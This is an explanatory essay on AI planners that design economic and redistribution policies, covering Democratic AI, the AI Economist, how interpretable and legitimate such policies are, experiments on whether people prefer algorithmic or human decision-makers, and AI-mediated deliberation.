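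Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to goals other than cooperation. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) looks for rules on how group members should pass on information and resources. Its simulated agents combine elements to discover new ones, and the group's score is the number of different elements it finds. An evolutionary algorithm, used in place of a neural network, writes candidate rules as computer code, tests them in simulation and refines the best. The resulting rules did up to 37% better than rules from earlier research, including in some tests with agents unlike those used in the search. These gains are for simulated groups, and people might pass on discoveries less reliably than the rules require.

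## Explaining a learned policy and deciding whether to adopt it

People can have good reason to refuse a policy that does well in every test. The shared-pool planner sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount. In a game, that costs a player a few pence. If a fisheries authority cancelled a boat's quota in the same way, the owner would want to know why, to appeal if the authority had recorded her catch wrongly, and to vote against the politicians who kept the rule. She can't do much of this if the only account of the policy is a list of network weights.

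Whether people understand a policy also affects whether it works. A tax changes how much people work only if they know roughly how much of their income they will keep. The AI Economist's simulated workers had a billion steps of practice and the Camelback players had help on screen, but taxpayers would have neither. If they misread an obscure tax schedule, the welfare gains from the simulation might not appear.

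Zheng and colleagues promised to release their simulation and sample training code, and they argue that any real policy built on such simulations should use code that outsiders can inspect. Publishing the code would let other economists rerun the simulation and find mistakes in it, but it would not tell a taxpayer what she would owe if she took a second job.

### Three routes to a policy people can read

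Researchers can limit the planner's inputs or memory. Democratic AI's planner has no memory, so in groups where the poor players have 4 coins each, there are only 11 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,375 possible sets of contributions, and an auditor could list the payouts for every one. If the planner used the whole history of the game, there would be more than 10³¹ possible histories by the tenth round.

A complete list does not by itself explain a policy, though. Koster and colleagues say that their mechanism is more complex than the hand-designed ones but that people can still put it into words. They also report that players rated it more transparent and predictable than the mechanism trained on selfish players. Its lack of memory can't explain this, because the other mechanism had no memory either. Players even rated it more transparent than equal sharing, the simplest rule in the study, a result Koster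 and colleagues find incongruous. The ratings may reflect how much players liked a mechanism more than how well they understood it. Asking players to predict their next payout would test their understanding better.

A planner given less information may perform worse. In the shared-pool game, a planner without memory did only slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues left the map out of their planner's inputs after finding in pilot runs that this made no difference to its performance. Researchers can find out how much a restriction lowers performance only by training the planner both with and without it.

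Another option is to fix a simple form in advance, such as tax brackets, and let the planner set the numbers. Any taxpayer can then work out what she owes from seven rates and six cut-offs, but she still can't tell why those rates were chosen. In the AI Economist, a neural network may also change the rates every year, so she can't use the current table to work out what she will owe after the next change.

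Zheng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between simplicity and welfare. Their learned taxes mix rising and falling rates, which makes them harder to explain than the US-style tax or the Saez tax, but they score higher on welfare. They leave measuring the trade-off to others. Retraining the planner with the condition that rates never fall as income rises would be a direct way to measure it. The drop in welfare would be the welfare given up, in that simulation, for a schedule that is easier to defend.

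A fixed form can also exclude policies that voters would never accept. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a tax plan from the AI Economist study that they think is unlikely to be politically palatable, with marginal rates above 50% at every income and up to 80% for people on lower incomes. A cap on the rates would rule it out, and the simulation could again estimate how much worse the capped policy would perform.

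The remaining approach is to let the planner search freely and then write a short rule that imitates what it learned. Researchers produced the interpolating formula for the shared pool this way, as well as the "encouragement" planner for networks of partners. The main advantage is that they don't have to guess the right form of the rule beforehand. The disadvantages are that the rule may leave out useful behaviour and that someone has to check it.

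If the authority adopts the short rule as its policy, people can hold the authority to that rule. But if it uses the network to set policy and offers the rule only as an explanation, the explanation is false whenever the network's output differs from the rule's.

### Does the short rule behave like the network?

Short rules can fail badly outside the range in which researchers tested them. In the interpolating formula, the weight on equal shares is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool and 200 is the most it can hold. If a manager applied the formula unchanged to a pool that can hold 400 units and now has 300, the weight would be about 7,482 instead of a number between 0 and 1. A player who made 30% of the previous round's returns would receive about −112,000 units.

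Anyone who reads the formula can see the fault and replace 200 with the new maximum. The network might do something equally strange at 300 units, but no one could tell from its weights. Short rules have this advantage regardless of how closely they match the network.

To check how well the rule matches the network, researchers should compare the two on all possible inputs, including rare ones, and report the largest gap rather than rely on average agreement in ordinary play. A rule could agree with the network in 99% of rounds but differ when somebody returns nothing after a long run of generous returns. The average error would be tiny, but people will dispute cases like this. Checking every input is feasible for a planner with 1,375 cases. For a planner with memory, a program could search for the histories on which the rule and the network disagree most.

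Comparing single decisions doesn't show how people respond to them. A slightly smaller allocation may lead a player to return less, which shrinks the pool and changes every later allocation. Researchers therefore need to run whole games under each policy as well, with group sizes, endowments and types of simulated player not used in training. For a final test with people, they should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and recruit enough groups to rule out a difference that large.

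Even a perfect match with the network doesn't guarantee sensible decisions far from the training conditions, because the network wasn't trained on them either. When the two disagree about a situation that neither was trained on, the network isn't necessarily right, and somebody has to judge which decision is more sensible.

### Would people rather have a person decide?

In Democratic AI, players didn't know which referee was human, so their votes for the learned mechanism show only that they liked its results. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that some players might have preferred a human referee if they had known.

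The main experiment in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) had 212 participants from the University of Hamburg's volunteer pool, nearly all students. Participants earned tokens from a coin toss (luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) and an intelligence-test puzzle (talent). They then saw a partner's earnings on screen and chose who should redistribute the pair's tokens, doing this six times with different partners. If the two disagreed, the computer picked one partner's choice at random.

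The human option was an uninvolved participant who received a flat payment and was told to make a fair decision. The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people in the UK and Germany. For example, when one partner had 100 effort tokens and the other had none, 76.48% of respondents left the tokens alone and 21.94% split them equally, so the algorithm chose those options with the same probabilities.

Participants chose the algorithm in about 64% of 1,152 choices. Chugunova and Luhan had expected this preference to depend on fear of bias. In some sessions they therefore revealed which of two paintings everyone preferred, a trivial difference that can still lead people to favour their own group. It changed almost nothing:

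| What participants knew about painting preferences | Choices for the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.3% |
| The human might favour them | 63.4% |
| No reason to expect bias either way | 63.5% |
| The human might favour their partner | 64.6% |

People who had earned more than their partner from effort or talent were somewhat more likely to choose the human.

After seeing the results, however, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than algorithmic ones on seven-point scales of satisfaction and fairness, with the redistribution itself held constant. When Chugunova and Luhan added sessions in which participants could not choose the decision-maker, the fairness difference halved to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant.

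Inconsistency mattered much more: a decision that fitted no recognisable principle, such as equal shares or rewarding merit, lowered the fairness rating by 1.38 points, whoever made it. Participants tolerated principles they did not share as long as the decision-maker applied one consistently. The algorithm was inconsistent in 13% of its decisions and the humans in 3%, because the algorithm drew separately for luck, effort and talent. This difference alone would lower the algorithm's average fairness rating by a further 0.14 points.

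Chugunova and Luhan suggest that a more consistent algorithm, such as Democratic AI's planner, might be better received. That is possible, but the planner's mechanism mixes ideas from different political traditions. Players might see the mixture as a principle of its own or as no principle at all, and it would take an experiment to find out which.

It is also unclear why participants chose the algorithm. The instructions described it as applying the judgements of several hundred people, so some may have preferred a crowd to a single stranger rather than a machine to a person. Attitudes to risk did not predict the choice, which is slight evidence against this explanation. A further study could test it by offering a panel of several hundred people as a third option.

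*Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026) reports a first study in which impartial reviewers could overrule a redistribution that affected other people's pay. They were no more likely to overrule an AI than a person. Those reviewers had incomplete information, so Paoli has registered a second study in which 300 reviewers will know whether luck or merit caused the inequality and can pay 30 cents to change the decision.

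People are more cautious when a mistake could lose someone their benefits. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a survey of 987 people in the US about welfare decisions. Participants compared an AI that would cut an eight-week wait by one to six weeks with public servants who would wrongly reject fewer claims. Those answering for themselves accepted a loss of about 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved. At that rate, a six-week saving would make up for only about 14 points. People who claimed welfare were more reluctant to accept the AI than those who didn't, so an average over the whole public would understate the objections of the people most affected.

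Being able to change a decision may matter more than having it explained. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) describes a 2019 study in which people judged a computed allocation fairer when they could alter it, but explanations of the procedure and the outcome had no such effect. Explanations are still useful, because people need to understand a policy to know what to change. But for an authority, offering an appeal is probably more important than publishing a clear rule.

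### If AI proposes and elected people decide

A policy can be popular without being legitimate. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate partly because citizens can take part in them and follow the reasons for them. Under algocracy (government by algorithm), an algorithm may reach better decisions by methods that nobody can follow, which leaves citizens less able to take part.

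Danaher models his argument on a familiar objection to rule by experts, that knowing better does not by itself give some people authority over everyone else. He considers resisting such systems and finding ways for people to work with them, but doubts that either will succeed unless people give up other things they value.

Koster and colleagues would leave adoption to elected representatives, which is a good approach for a fixed rule. Legislators already vote on tax schedules that few of them could derive, and they can read, amend and repeal them. The approach is much weaker for a planner that resets tax rates every year, because a legislature that adopted one would be handing over future decisions rather than choosing a policy.

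The reply also depends on the people in charge catching a bad proposal. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues gave 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany AI recommendations on hiring or lending, some fair and some biased. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Drawing on the first study of reviewers, Paoli similarly warns in *Working Papers* that people who treat AI and human decisions alike won't scrutinise the AI excessively but may also miss its mistakes. These results are only indirect evidence about legislation, because a parliament has more time and an opposition with a motive to find faults.

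Whoever builds the simulation and sets its objective has already shaped the policymaker's choice. In the pandemic study, the recommended federal payments depended heavily on the weight given to health. A minister who saw the result for only one weight could only accept or reject a recommendation based on somebody else's values. Zheng and colleagues warn that people could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and use the AI's results to hide what they had done. They add that a simulation that underrepresents some communities or kinds of worker could produce biased recommendations even if nobody intended it.

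Ministries' existing economic models have the same weakness, so this is no reason to leave things as they are. But a planner searches through far more policies than an official does, and it will find ones that score well because of errors in the model. Elected politicians would be in a stronger position if they set the objective themselves, saw the best policies under several objectives, and published the code so that opponents could rerun the simulation with different assumptions.

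### Voting after experience and talking beforehand

The players in Democratic AI voted on mechanisms they had experienced, so they didn't need to understand a description or trust anyone's forecast. But they couldn't give reasons, persuade one another or ask for a third option.

Deliberation allows all of this, and AI can assist with it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language-model mediator for small groups discussing social and political questions. Participants first wrote their opinions. The mediator drafted several group statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, and put forward those likely to win the widest support. Participants then criticised the leading statement, and the mediator revised it.

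The study had 5,734 participants. In a direct comparison, they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and they rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members also tended to agree more after deliberating. The researchers found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority position. They replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

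The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, so they are a modest baseline, much like the beginners who refereed in Democratic AI. Agreeing on a statement also doesn't settle policy, since a group may endorse "reward effort but protect the poor" and then disagree about the tax rates that would do it. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* cites research in which people preferred different principles of distribution in abstract scenarios than in concrete examples.

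The two methods could make up for each other's gaps. A representative group could deliberate about the objective and the limits that no policy may cross. Researchers could then train planners within those limits, let people experience the resulting policies in a game, and report the results to the group before anyone voted. The mediator would also need checking, because it drafts the statements and so influences what people agree on.

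### Has any government used one?

Tacchetti and colleagues' 2025 review describes no government or public body that has adopted a policy designed by a trained planner. An agency could have tried one without publishing the results, but there is no documented case to learn from.

Governments do use related tools. Mechanisms that economists designed by hand match organs with patients and applicants with schools. Chugunova and Luhan mention algorithms that estimate whether US prisoners will reoffend, direct police patrols and monitor tax payments. These algorithms help officials deal with individual cases, whereas a trained planner would set rules for everyone.

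The researchers who build such planners advise against using them yet. Zheng and colleagues describe their results as a first step, "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". They add that people from many disciplines will have to agree on how realistic a simulation must be before it can support real policy. Koster and colleagues call Democratic AI a research method, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". Tacchetti and colleagues give the same warning about the whole field, especially where policies affect the distribution of wealth or public health, though they argue that experiments are still useful for learning about the risks.
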